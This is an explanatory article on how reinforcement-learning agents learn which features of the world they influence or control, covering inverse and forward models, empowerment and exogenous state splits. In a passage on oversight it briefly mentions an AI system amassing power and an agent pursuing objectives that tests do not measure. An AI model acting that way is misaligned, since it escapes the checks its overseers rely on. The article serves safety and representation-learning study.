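# Learning which features of the world an agent controls, and how reliable that is

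## What it means for an agent to influence a feature of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that can change them. Examples include a robot, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that operates a web browser. Some of what happens around an agent results from its actions, and the rest would have happened anyway. Researchers who study controllable features look for ways to learn this difference from experience, usually from records of the agent's sensor readings and actions. Engineers want this so that a robot can ignore things like a flickering screen behind its workbench. Safety researchers want it because anyone who hopes to limit or supervise a machine's effects must first know what it can affect.

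An agent and its environment influence each other. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) speculatively defines an agent as a system whose inputs can affect what it does and whose outputs can affect what it later observes. A wall clock is not an agent under this definition, because nothing that happens in the room affects the time it shows.

### A robot and its models

An example of an agent is a robot in a cold-storage warehouse, with wheels, an arm and a camera. At each moment, its sensors deliver an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy is the rule that selects an action, such as a motor command to the arm, based on its observations. The observations depend on the state, which is the full condition of the robot and the warehouse. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. A feature is any property of the state that somebody might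 want to track, such as the position of a box or the temperature of a room.

An observation usually contains less information than the state. One photograph of a rolling trolley does not show its speed, so *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of simulated robots with distracting backgrounds, stacks three consecutive frames into each observation. An observation also contains far too much detail, such as the grain of the cardboard. An encoder is a learned function that condenses observations into a short list of numbers. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a map from sequences of observations to a smaller space in which the policy can operate, and adds that not every such map is useful.

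Two further models connect those numbers with actions. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. Given "box by the door" and "push left", it predicts a box further to the left. An inverse model infers the action from the states before and after it, $\hat{a}_t = g(s_t, s_{t+k})$, where $k$ is the number of steps between the two. Given the two positions of the box, it infers "push left". Researchers often train the encoder, forward model and inverse model together, as in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026). That paper also notes that good predictions alone do not ensure that the encoder keeps the agent's physical state and drops irrelevant scenery.

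### Influence as a difference between probabilities

An agent influences a feature if a different action would change the probabilities of that feature's later values. In symbols, an agent in state $s$ influences feature $F$ if there are two actions $a$ and $a'$ and a delay of $k \geq 1$ steps for which

$$P(F_{t+k} \mid S_t = s,\ do(A_t = a)) \;\neq\; P(F_{t+k} \mid S_t = s,\ do(A_t = a')).$$

The $do$ notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the action from outside, overriding the policy's choice. The same policy chooses all later actions in both cases, so any difference in $F$ comes from the choice between $a$ and $a'$. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) treats causal understanding in general as knowledge of how interventions change a distribution.

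Without the intervention, the formula would pick up mere correlation. Suppose the robot's program switches on a headlamp whenever clouds darken the skylights. Lamp and clouds then go together almost perfectly in the logs, and a model trained on them could misclassify the clouds as something the robot controls. If an engineer instead switches the lamp on at random moments, the clouds do not respond. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to a measure described below, states that ordinary records can replace such an experiment only when one can rule out any common cause of action and outcome, and any effect of the outcome on the action. Only a log that includes the cloud cover allows a fair comparison of lamp on and lamp off under the same sky.

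Influence also depends on the state $s$ in the formula. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) give the example of a robot arm that can move an object on a table only when the two are close enough to touch. Under their definition, whether the agent has influence depends on the situation, not on the action it takes. An arm beside the object influences where the object ends up even if the arm moves away, because another action would have knocked the object. By the same reasoning, a warehouse robot standing idle next to an open door influences the temperature behind the door, because it could have shut it.

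Seitzer and colleagues also prove that an agent's action influences a feature in a given state if the action and the feature's next value are dependent under at least one policy that chooses actions by intervention. To rule out influence in that state, the two must be independent under a policy that gives every possible action some chance. One good experiment can therefore establish an influence, but showing that there is none requires trying everything the agent could do in that state.

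The definition can miss influence, as an example in Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) shows. Someone bets heads or tails on a fair coin, and the person who tosses it does not know the bet. However the coin lands, the bet determines whether the bettor wins. But the probability of winning is one half for either bet, so the two distributions are equal and the bet has no influence under the formula. Heckerman and Shachter call a variable "responsive" to a decision if it would differ between two choices in some possible state of the world, so winning is responsive to the bet. Their notion is more faithful, but nobody can observe what the other bet would have brought on the same toss. Learning methods have only repeated trials, which they can use to estimate probabilities.

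### Control, and things that merely stand in the way

Control is a stronger relation than influence. An agent controls a feature if it can bring the feature to a value it chooses. A robot that bumps a tall stack of boxes influences where each box lands but doesn't control it. *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) gives a strict version of this idea, in which an action is "effective" for a variable if it sets the variable to a given value whatever the starting state. For example, the skill "shut the door" is effective if the door ends up shut from any starting angle. The actions Cohen has in mind are whole skills like this one, because single motor commands rarely amount to a meaningful intervention. The $a$ in the formula above can likewise stand for a longer course of action.

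An agent can have complete influence over a feature of the world and no control over it. Suppose an operator asks a robot to take boxes to one of three loading bays, but the bay numbers have been scrambled so that every request sends the box to a wrong bay. No request succeeds, yet an onlooker who knew the scrambling could infer each request with certainty from the box's destination. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that relabelling outcomes leaves the information linking goals to outcomes unchanged but can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed. An operator who noticed the pattern could regain control by deliberately asking for the wrong bay, so control depends partly on what the agent knows.

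Published papers use these terms more loosely. Seitzer and colleagues say that an agent is "in control" of an object when, by the formula above, it influences the object. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses "controllable" in a similarly wide sense, for every variable that an action affects, directly or through other variables.

A robot cannot move a fixed wall, so it has no influence on the wall, but the wall changes what the action "drive forward" does. Wang and colleagues call such features action-relevant because, although the agent cannot change them, they alter how its actions affect the things it can change. Their example is an obstacle that may block a door. The wall counts as part of the endogenous state, together with everything the robot influences. The clouds over the warehouse are exogenous because they neither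 respond to the robot nor alter what its actions do. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, where the endogenous state includes both an object that a robot arm can manipulate and an obstacle in the arm's way.

### Direct, indirect, delayed and unobserved influence

Influence is direct when an action changes a feature with no other feature in between, as when a motor command bends a robot's arm. If the arm then pushes a box, the command influences the box indirectly, through the arm and its contact with the box. The boundary between direct and indirect influence depends partly on the observation rate. At one observation per second, the push and the box's movement fall within the same step, so the command seems to move the box directly, whereas a thousand observations per second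 show the arm moving before the box.

The robot then drives through the door of a chilled room and leaves it open. The door juts into the corridor, so a worker who usually walks that way takes another route. This is also indirect influence, with the worker's decision as one of its links. Over the next few hours, the room warms up. This influence is delayed because many steps separate the action from the change, and comparing the room one second before and one second after the robot passed would not reveal it. Behind the chilled room is a storeroom with no camera or thermometer, where the goods spoil. This influence is unobserved because the feature it changes never appears in the data. It is also indirect and delayed, and a model could not learn about it from the robot's own recordings, however many it was trained on.

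In the causal graphs of Wang and colleagues, arrows run from each variable to those it affects one step later. Indirect and delayed influence both appear as longer paths, such as from an action to a door, then to the room temperature, then to the goods. A method that has found every arrow can follow the whole path. If nobody measured one of the variables along it, the graph has a gap there, so Wang and colleagues assume that the data show the full state.

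### Measuring influence in bits

The formula answers yes or no. To say how much an agent influences a feature, researchers use mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A; F) = H(F) - H(F \mid A).$$

Here $H(F)$ is the entropy of $F$, or its uncertainty in bits, and $H(F \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the action $A$ is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none.

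Suppose the robot has two actions, push and wait, and takes each half of the time. If the box moves exactly when the robot pushes, knowing the action removes the one bit of uncertainty about whether the box moved, so the mutual information is 1 bit. On a sticky floor, a push might succeed only half of the time. The box then moves in a quarter of all trials, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. No uncertainty remains if we know the robot waited, but one bit remains if we know it pushed, so the average is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. If the box is bolted to the floor, the mutual information is zero.

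The result depends on the robot's habits. A robot that always pushes has zero mutual information with the box, because its action is never in doubt, even though it moves the box half of the time. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the number alone does not tell which quantity acts on which. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced in 2005, avoids both problems. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states, taken over every way of choosing the actions:

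$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_t, \ldots, a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1};\ S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s).$$

On the sticky floor, the maximum is 0.32 bits, which the robot reaches by pushing 40% of the time. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about.

Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment for an agent that moves about a grid and can take five steps. On an empty grid it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's position adds to the outcomes the agent can produce. When they removed the box's position from the agent's sensor readings, empowerment fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could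 still push the box.

That last result follows from their definition, which uses the agent's sensor readings where the formula above uses the state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defend this choice in a companion paper, *Empowerment*, with the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, the patient will never know of this control. The definition is a reasonable account of what an agent can use, but it leaves out effects the agent doesn't perceive, which matter to somebody worried about goods in an unmonitored storeroom. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) defines empowerment over hidden states to capture an agent's true influence. This version, however, averages over the actions the agent takes under its own policy, so an option the agent never uses adds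 nothing.

Empowerment is also a single number for the whole world, so it can't be used to tell which features the agent influences. Seitzer and colleagues compute the mutual information between the action and one object at a time, under randomly chosen actions, and treat the object as influenced when the value passes a threshold. In a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, their learned estimate had an average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for a rule that only checks for contact. Correct labels were hard to obtain even in simulation, so the reference labels were based on a rough estimate of how far the arm could move in one step.

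### A complete list or a short one

Someone training the robot to fetch boxes has reason to prefer a short list of features, because each additional variable gives a model another chance to learn a coincidence. When Wang and colleagues tested forward models that predict each variable from all the others, accuracy on unfamiliar states dropped by 60 to 90 per cent in some of the more complex environments, while a model that kept only the necessary dependencies stayed accurate. Their method still retains every variable the agent can change. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most tasks involve only a few of those variables, and they keep only those that affect the reward, the score that training maximises.

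A list of the features an agent influences can leave out features its task depends on. As Wang and colleagues point out, a self-driving car cannot change a traffic light, so a list of what the car influences omits the light. A car trained on that list alone could not obey the signal. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) separates whether the agent can change a feature from whether the feature matters for the reward. If the robot's task is to bring pallets in before it rains, the clouds belong on the trainer's list, but the temperature of the chilled room does not unless the reward depends on it.

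For somebody who limits or oversees the robot, that omission is dangerous because it can lead to the loss of the storeroom, whereas a superfluous entry only slows the robot's learning somewhat. An impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward for changing the world beyond its task, cannot penalise a change in a feature that it does not track. Song and colleagues warn of a similar gap in tests built around set goals, which can miss an agent that pursues objectives the tests do not measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want measures of power for a related reason, to recognise an AI system that is amassing power and to track how much people retain.

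A literally complete list, though, would never end. The formula counts any difference in probabilities, however small, so the list would have to include the tiny fraction of a degree by which the robot's motors warm the chilled room. Somebody has to decide how large a difference must be to go on the list, and a threshold that suits a pallet of tinned soup may be much too coarse for a crate of vaccines.

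## Features that reveal the last action

The easiest way to find the features an agent influences is to use its own log, which records each action with the observations just before and after it. Anything the action changed between those observations can help identify the action. A one-step inverse model predicts the action from the two observations, and the encoder that processes them first learns to keep the features that reveal those changes.

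### Guessing the action from two images

The encoder $\phi$ turns two consecutive observations into $z_t = \phi(o_t)$ and $z_{t+1} = \phi(o_{t+1})$. From these, the inverse model assigns a probability to each possible action. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = -\log p(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}).$$

The error is zero when the model gives the logged action a probability of one, and it grows as that probability falls. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, the error can instead be the squared difference between the predicted and actual actions. Training propagates the error back through the inverse model into the encoder and adjusts both. Nobody needs to label the images, because the log already records the actions.

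Suppose the warehouse robot picks at random from four commands: roll left, roll right, raise the arm and lower the arm. Without images, a model can do no better than chance, so its loss is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per action. If the encoder keeps the robot's position but not the height of its arm, the model can identify both rolling commands but can't distinguish the two arm commands. Its loss is then zero for rolling commands and one bit for arm commands, or 0.5 bits on average. Training can remove the remaining loss only by making the encoder keep the arm's height. Keeping the clouds above the skylights would not reduce the loss, because the robot's commands don't affect how they drift.

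The same holds in general. Split each observation into an endogenous state $s$ and an exogenous state $e$, write $s'$ and $e'$ for their values one step later, and let $\pi$ be the policy that collected the data. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, e, s', e') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(e' \mid e)}{\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b)\, P(e' \mid e)} = P(a \mid s, s').$$

The factor $P(e' \mid e)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Lamb and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of steps between the two observations, provided the policy ignores the exogenous state. The robot with the cloud-triggered headlamp violates this condition, so the clouds help to predict its actions, and training will tend to keep information about the clouds.

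The loss is the same whether the encoder drops the clouds or keeps them. Lamb and colleagues point out that an encoder that copied the entire image would do just as well on the loss, so they also limit how much information their encoder can pass on. An encoder can also reach a low loss without representing everything the action changed. When the arm pushes a box, the arm's own movement is enough to identify the command, so the encoder can leave out the box. The section on indirect influence discusses this problem.

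### Curiosity and the noisy television

The best-known use of this loss is a method for making agents curious, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. A curious agent earns a reward for being surprised, meaning that its forward model predicted the next observation badly. If the agent measures surprise in pixels, leaves moving in a breeze can hold its attention forever, because nobody can predict where each leaf will be. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a vehicle that somebody else drives, but not the leaves. They trained the encoder with the inverse loss and measured surprise in the encodings:

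$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the forward model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the scale.

They tested the method in a maze based on the video game *Doom*, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. From 270 steps away, an agent without curiosity never learned to reach the vest, while the curious agent reached a perfect score. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, while a version that measured surprise in pixels always failed. They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the test from 270 steps away. The agent with inverse features still had a perfect score, but the pixel version did far worse than it had without the noise.

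This is decent evidence that the features left out the noise, though the test measured the agent's score and not the contents of its encodings. White noise is also an easy distractor because it is unrelated to the agent's actions or to its own past. The loss does not push the encoder to represent the vehicle until the vehicle changes the visible effects of the agent's actions, which may be at the moment of the crash.

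In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) raise a similar worry, that inverse features may miss important things the agent cannot immediately affect. They ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, mostly with curiosity as the only reward. Agents with inverse features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. But agents with an untrained, random encoder did so in 70%, and the inverse features beat the random ones in only 55% of games. A curious agent's high game score is therefore weak evidence that its features track what it controls. In *Super Mario Bros.*, however, the inverse features carried over from a daytime level to a night-time one, while the random features did not.

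Burda and colleagues also built a maze with a television in it and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although the agent eventually reached the goal consistently in some long runs. The white noise in the earlier test flickered regardless of what the agent did, but a new picture on the television reveals that the agent has just changed the channel. Training therefore favors an encoder that keeps enough of the picture to register the change. The forward model cannot predict which channel will come up, so its prediction error stays high.

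A curious agent can get stuck watching the television. The television still belongs on a list of what the agent influences, because the agent affects the picture without controlling it.

### Training a forward and an inverse model together

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions before the agent takes them. A straightforward way to build one is to train an encoder and a forward model together until the predicted encodings match the real ones. This training can fail through collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every observation. The forward model then predicts that output perfectly, so the loss is zero even though the encodings contain no information about the observations.

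Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent it by adding the inverse loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \hat{a}_t - a_t \rVert^2.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the inverse part counts. If the encoder collapses, the inverse model receives the same input every time, so its best prediction is the average action, which gives an error equal to the variance of the actions. Any lower error requires encodings that vary across observations.

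In the curiosity method, only the inverse error adjusts the encoder, whereas here both errors do. The forward error penalizes the encoder for keeping unpredictable distractors, which the inverse loss alone does not do. If the encoder kept a randomly moving object, the forward model would fail to predict it, and the inverse model would gain nothing. The penalty would be small for a distractor that moves predictably, like the second hand of a clock.

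The first tests used coloured dots on a white square. Each action shifted one or more dots, and the encoder had 64 numbers available to describe the image. Ivashkov and colleagues then counted the independent directions in which the encodings varied appreciably. A single dot that the agent could move horizontally and vertically gave two. They went on to four harder arrangements:

| Dots in the image | Controllable directions | Directions in the encodings |
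|---|---|---|
| Two dots, moved separately | 4 | 4 |
| Two dots that move together | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled dot, one moving at random | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate dots, a pair that moves together, one moving at random | 6 | 6 |

The encoder ignored the random dot each time. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero in the single-dot test, it encoded every image almost identically. These conditions were ideal because positions and movements were random, so the data covered nearly everything and no distractor was correlated with an action. The next section describes distractors that made the method collapse.

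In a further experiment, a small triangle slid and turned at random, and only the record of its actions changed. One version of the log listed only the slides as actions, and the other also listed the turns. Ivashkov and colleagues froze each trained encoder and used a second network to redraw the image from the encoding. The redrawn image showed a round blur in the right place when only the slides were logged, and a sharp triangle pointing the right way when the turns were logged too. The features therefore depend on which commands are logged as well as on what happens in the world. If a warehouse log left out the commands to a robot's arm, an encoder trained on it could leave out the arm, even if the arm knocked over many boxes.

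For planning, the researchers gave the model images of the current situation and the goal. A search procedure tried many action sequences in the forward model and chose the one whose predicted final encoding was closest to the goal's. They compared this model with one that avoids collapse by pushing its encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution. The two did about equally well at moving between two rooms, positioning a jointed arm and pushing a T-shaped block. At moving a cube on a table with a robot gripper, the model with the inverse loss succeeded 84% of the time and the other 59%.

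The gap is large, but the comparison was not quite even. Ivashkov and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each task, with values from 0.1 to 30, while the rival method used a single weight throughout. The rival also predicted from one encoded frame, although its original version uses three on the cube task. The choice of $\lambda$ matters a good deal, because 0.1 worked best for the two rooms but left the jointed arm performing almost at random.

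The paper lists several limitations. The method assumes that two consecutive observations reveal the action, which fails when different actions produce the same visible change. For example, if a door's bolt is hidden, the images before and after look the same whether the robot sends "lock the door" or does nothing. The encoder also works on single frames, so it cannot capture speed. If the policy that collected the data was biased, things the agent cannot control may correlate with its actions and end up in the features, as with the headlamp and the clouds. The encoder may discard information that a later task needs, which the researchers consider a strength of the method. All the evidence comes from simulated tasks of moderate size. There is also no proof that the encoder finds the true endogenous state, since the existing guarantees concern multi-step inverse models in worlds with a finite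 number of states.

### Six stations encoded as three

A one-step inverse model can score perfectly and still miss something the agent controls. Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) gave an early counterexample in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, and Lamb and colleagues work through a simple one. For example, the warehouse robot could run on a circular track with six stations, with stations 1 to 3 in the chilled room and 4 to 6 in the storeroom. Its two actions are "forward", which moves it to the next station, and "back", which moves it to the previous one.

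Now suppose the encoder gives stations 1 and 4 the same code, X, stations 2 and 5 the code Y, and stations 3 and 6 the code Z. The log then contains six kinds of example:

| Code before | Code after | Action |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | forward |
| Y | Z | forward |
| Z | X | forward |
| Y | X | back |
| Z | Y | back |
| X | Z | back |

Each pair of codes occurs with at most one action, so the inverse model makes no errors. But the features are the same in the chilled room and the storeroom, although the robot can get from one room to the other in three moves. Adding a forward model would not expose the mistake, because "forward" always leads from X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the forward loss is also zero. The combined loss of Ivashkov and colleagues would therefore not rule out these codes either.

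The problem arises because the inverse model compares only neighbouring stations, and any two neighbours have different codes. Misra and colleagues use a stricter test for whether two observations show the same state. Every action must lead from both to the same next observations with the same probabilities, and both must imply the same probabilities for which observation and action came before. Stations 1 and 4 fail this test because "forward" leads from station 1 to station 2 and from station 4 to station 5.

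Their algorithm learns such distinctions by training a classifier to tell real transitions from impostors, whose final observation comes from another transition. "Station 1, forward, station 5" is an impostor. With the merged codes, it looks identical to the real "station 1, forward, station 2", so merging now raises the error. However, a slowly changing background can also expose an impostor, so training can lead the encoder to keep the background. Lamb and colleagues note that contrastive methods like this one are prone to picking up exogenous noise.

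They also found the merging error on a real robot arm, which moved at random for six hours among nine positions in a three-by-three grid. Walls separated some of the positions, and a television and flashing lights were in view. The one-step inverse model discarded the television and lights but merged the three positions of the middle row, as the theory predicts, because the arm could not move directly between any two of them. They tested each encoder with a probe, a small model trained on the encoder's frozen output to test what it contains. The probe recovered the arm's true position 86.75% of the time for the one-step model and 99.83% of the time for their multi-step method, which a later section covers.

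An encoder does not always merge distant places. In the two-room task of Ivashkov and colleagues, the encodings formed a faithful map of both rooms, with an empty band where the wall stood. Perhaps a smooth encoder finds such a map easier to learn than one that merges distant places. But the loss alone does not guarantee such a map, and measuring only how well the model predicts actions would not reveal which kind it had learned.

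### A perfect inverse score and half the reward

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, ask whether an agent can learn the best policy from features like these. They express the aim of an inverse model as a quantity to maximise:

$$I(A_t; Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+1}).$$

The last term equals the lowest average inverse loss that any model can reach with those encodings. The analysis assumes data from every state and models of unlimited accuracy, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

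Their counterexample is a small world in which an encoder merges two states. The first action leads to a reward from one state, and the second action leads to a reward from the other. Two junctions in the warehouse could work like this, with a charging point to the left of one and to the right of the other. The view after the turn shows which way the robot went, so the merged features still reach the best possible inverse score. But a policy that uses these features cannot tell the junctions apart, so it gets a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy. Training the features to also predict the immediate reward does not help if that reward is the same at both junctions.

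Rakelly and colleagues also tried a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained the encoder on 50,000 random moves, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. With inverse features, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower score than with features trained to predict what comes next. Another network could not recover the fruit's position accurately from the inverse features, and coloured circles in the background made the results worse.

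The six stations are a more serious problem than the fruit for a list of what an agent influences. The fruit falls the same way wherever the paddle is, so it is exogenous and the encoder is meant to leave it out. A low score in the game is therefore no objection to such a list. The robot moves between the stations by its own actions, but the features do not distinguish them, and the loss does not rise as a result. The two junctions are more like the stations than the fruit. The difference between them changes where a turn leads, so it belongs to the endogenous state. If the robot can drive from one junction to the other, that difference also belongs on the list.

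Leaving out the fruit can still cause problems. The agent has no influence on where the fruit falls, but it does influence whether the fruit lands on the paddle, and features without the fruit cannot represent that. Rakelly and colleagues also use the example of the self-driving car at a traffic light. The car does not control the light, but its actions determine whether it crosses on red. The same problem arises with collisions, which involve one thing the agent moves and another that it may not move.

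Features that maximise *forward* information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, would include both the fruit and the traffic light as far as they are predictable. Rakelly and colleagues prove that such features are sufficient for learning the best policy under any reward. However, they must also retain everything else that is predictable, including the slow drift of the clouds, and they do not show which parts the agent influences.

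## Splitting the world into a controllable and an uncontrollable part

A model that learns everything predictable stores falling fruit and drifting clouds alongside the things the agent moves, without marking which is which. Another approach keeps both kinds of feature but stores them separately, in a "controllable" part and an "uncontrollable" part. Someone who wants to know what a robot can affect could then read only the controllable part. Whether they should rely on it depends on the split's assumptions about the world and on how well training finds the split.

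### A world in two independent parts

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's world. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced a version called the exogenous block Markov decision process. Their example is an agent walking past a pond. Its position on the path is the endogenous state $s$, and the ducks, the ripples and the changing light make up the exogenous state $e$. The two parts move separately and together produce the observation $o$:

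$$P(s', e' \mid s, e, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(e' \mid e), \qquad o \sim q(o \mid s, e).$$

The factor $P(e' \mid e)$ contains neither the action nor $s$, so in the warehouse example the clouds must drift the same way whatever the robot does. A worker who steps aside for the robot cannot be exogenous, and a later section covers this case.

The factor $P(s' \mid s, a)$ does not contain $e$, so exogenous variables cannot alter the effects of the robot's actions. If rain drips through a skylight and makes the floor slippery, the rain must be part of the endogenous state, even though the robot has no influence on it. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an earlier proposal, allows the exogenous part to affect the endogenous part, so the rain could stay exogenous under its definition.

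Because the formula multiplies the two factors, it holds only if no chance event affects both parts at once. A power cut that stops the robot and darkens the lamps would violate this. Efroni and colleagues also assume that the two parts start out independently, which fails if the robot always begins its shift in the chilled room on cloudy days and at the loading bay on sunny ones.

The word "block" refers to one more assumption, that no observation can come from two different states. Each observation therefore determines both the controllable and the uncontrollable part of the state. Efroni and colleagues consider this natural for rich observations such as camera images, but it fails when the observation doesn't show part of the state, such as a hidden bolt or an unmonitored storeroom.

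These assumptions make the learning problem much smaller. For example, if a robot can be in 100 positions under 1,000 patterns of cloud, the world has 100,000 states, but a learner only needs to tell apart the 100 endogenous states, which are the robot's positions.

### One world, several valid splits

Even when every assumption holds, the split may not be unique. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) proves this with a world of four observations. In an equivalent example, a robot is at either the left or the right dock, next to a lamp that alternates between red and green at every step. The robot can stay or move to the other dock. The obvious split makes the robot's position endogenous and the lamp's color exogenous.

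Now define a "match" as left with red or right with green:

| Now | After "stay" | After "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Left, red (match) | Left, green (no match) | Right, green (match) |
| Right, green (match) | Right, red (no match) | Left, red (match) |
| Left, green (no match) | Left, red (match) | Right, red (no match) |
| Right, red (no match) | Right, green (match) | Left, green (no match) |

"Stay" always flips the match and "move" always preserves it, so the next value of the match can be predicted from its current value and the action, without knowing the state of the lamp. The match and the lamp together also determine everything in the image. The match is therefore just as small and as good an endogenous state as the dock.

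By the definition of influence used so far, the robot influences both the dock and the match, because choosing "move" over "stay" changes the next value of either. The lamp is exogenous under both splits, but what counts as a change differs between them. When the robot stands still, its dock stays the same but the match flips at every step, whereas when it shuttles between the docks, the match never changes. Under the second split, penalising every change in the endogenous state would therefore penalise the idle robot but not the moving one. Comparing the result of "move" with the result "stay" would have had shows a difference under both splits, so it is a safer way to measure what the robot did.

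This ambiguity depends on the lamp changing colour in a perfectly regular pattern. If the lamp changed colour at random, the match would change with it, and the second split would violate the independence assumption.

Levine and colleagues note that Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed a single true endogenous state. Levine and colleagues instead accept any valid split with the fewest endogenous states. Without such a rule, a learner could call the whole world endogenous and leave the exogenous part constant. The minimum number of endogenous states also depends on the other assumptions. In a second example, with ten observations, five endogenous states are enough if the two parts may start out correlated. If they must start independently, the only valid split has ten. Levine and colleagues prefer five, because the agent cannot control the distinctions that the five-state version leaves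 out.

The 2018 proposal has a similar preference, because it looks for the largest exogenous part that fits the data. This suits someone who trains a robot, but it is risky for someone who oversees one when data are limited, because a feature the robot rarely affects is easy to mistake for an exogenous one.

### Two predictors, only one of which receives the action

Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, learn a split directly from images. Their encoder produces two lists of numbers, $z^c$ for controllable features and $z^u$ for uncontrollable ones, and a separate forward model predicts the next value of each:

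$$\hat{z}^c_{t+1} = z^c_t + T_c(z^c_t, z^u_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{z}^u_{t+1} = z^u_t + T_u(z^u_t).$$

If the encoder stored the height of the robot's arm in $z^u$, the second model would have to predict that height without receiving the "raise" or "lower" command as input. Its error would stay high, so training would tend to move the height information into $z^c$.

This only works if the robot's actions vary. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that giving a predictor the action improves its predictions only to the extent that the robot acts differently in the same state. If the robot pushes every box it meets, a model without the action can predict the box's movement equally well, so the box can end up in the uncontrollable part.

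Prediction error also doesn't keep the clouds out of $z^c$, because the first model can predict them while ignoring the action. Kooi and colleagues therefore add an adversarial loss. A third network learns to predict $z^u$ from $z^c$, and training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions worse. Another loss pushes the encodings of different images apart to prevent collapse.

The first forward model takes $z^u$ as input as well as $z^c$ because walls change what "drive forward" does. For the same reason, a wall would be endogenous in the block model, but here it belongs in the uncontrollable part. This classification is better for listing what the agent influences.

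In a game where the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, the encoder put the paddle in $z^c$ and the ball in $z^u$, even though $z^c$ had a spare number that could have represented the ball. In randomly generated mazes, $z^c$ became a recognisable map of the agent's positions and $z^u$ a picture of the walls. When Kooi and colleagues replaced the first forward model with an inverse model, the map lost its structure, and an agent trained on those features did poorly. In a dead end, three of the four commands have the same visible result, so an inverse model can't tell which of them was given. A forward model can still predict the result of each.

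These results are clean, but the researchers knew what the encodings should look like. They chose the size of each part by estimating how many numbers it needed, and they tuned the training settings by inspecting plots of the encodings. An engineer with an unfamiliar warehouse would not know what those plots should show. Kooi and colleagues also caution that controllability may be a matter of degree in more complex worlds.

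### When the agent and gravity move the same block

A block on a tilted table slides down by itself and also moves when the agent pushes it, so its position does not fit neatly into either the controllable or the uncontrollable part. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that a hard partition of the state suits such cases badly, and instead divides each change in the state into two effects. The "world effect" is the change expected if the agent did nothing at this step, and the "action effect" is the rest.

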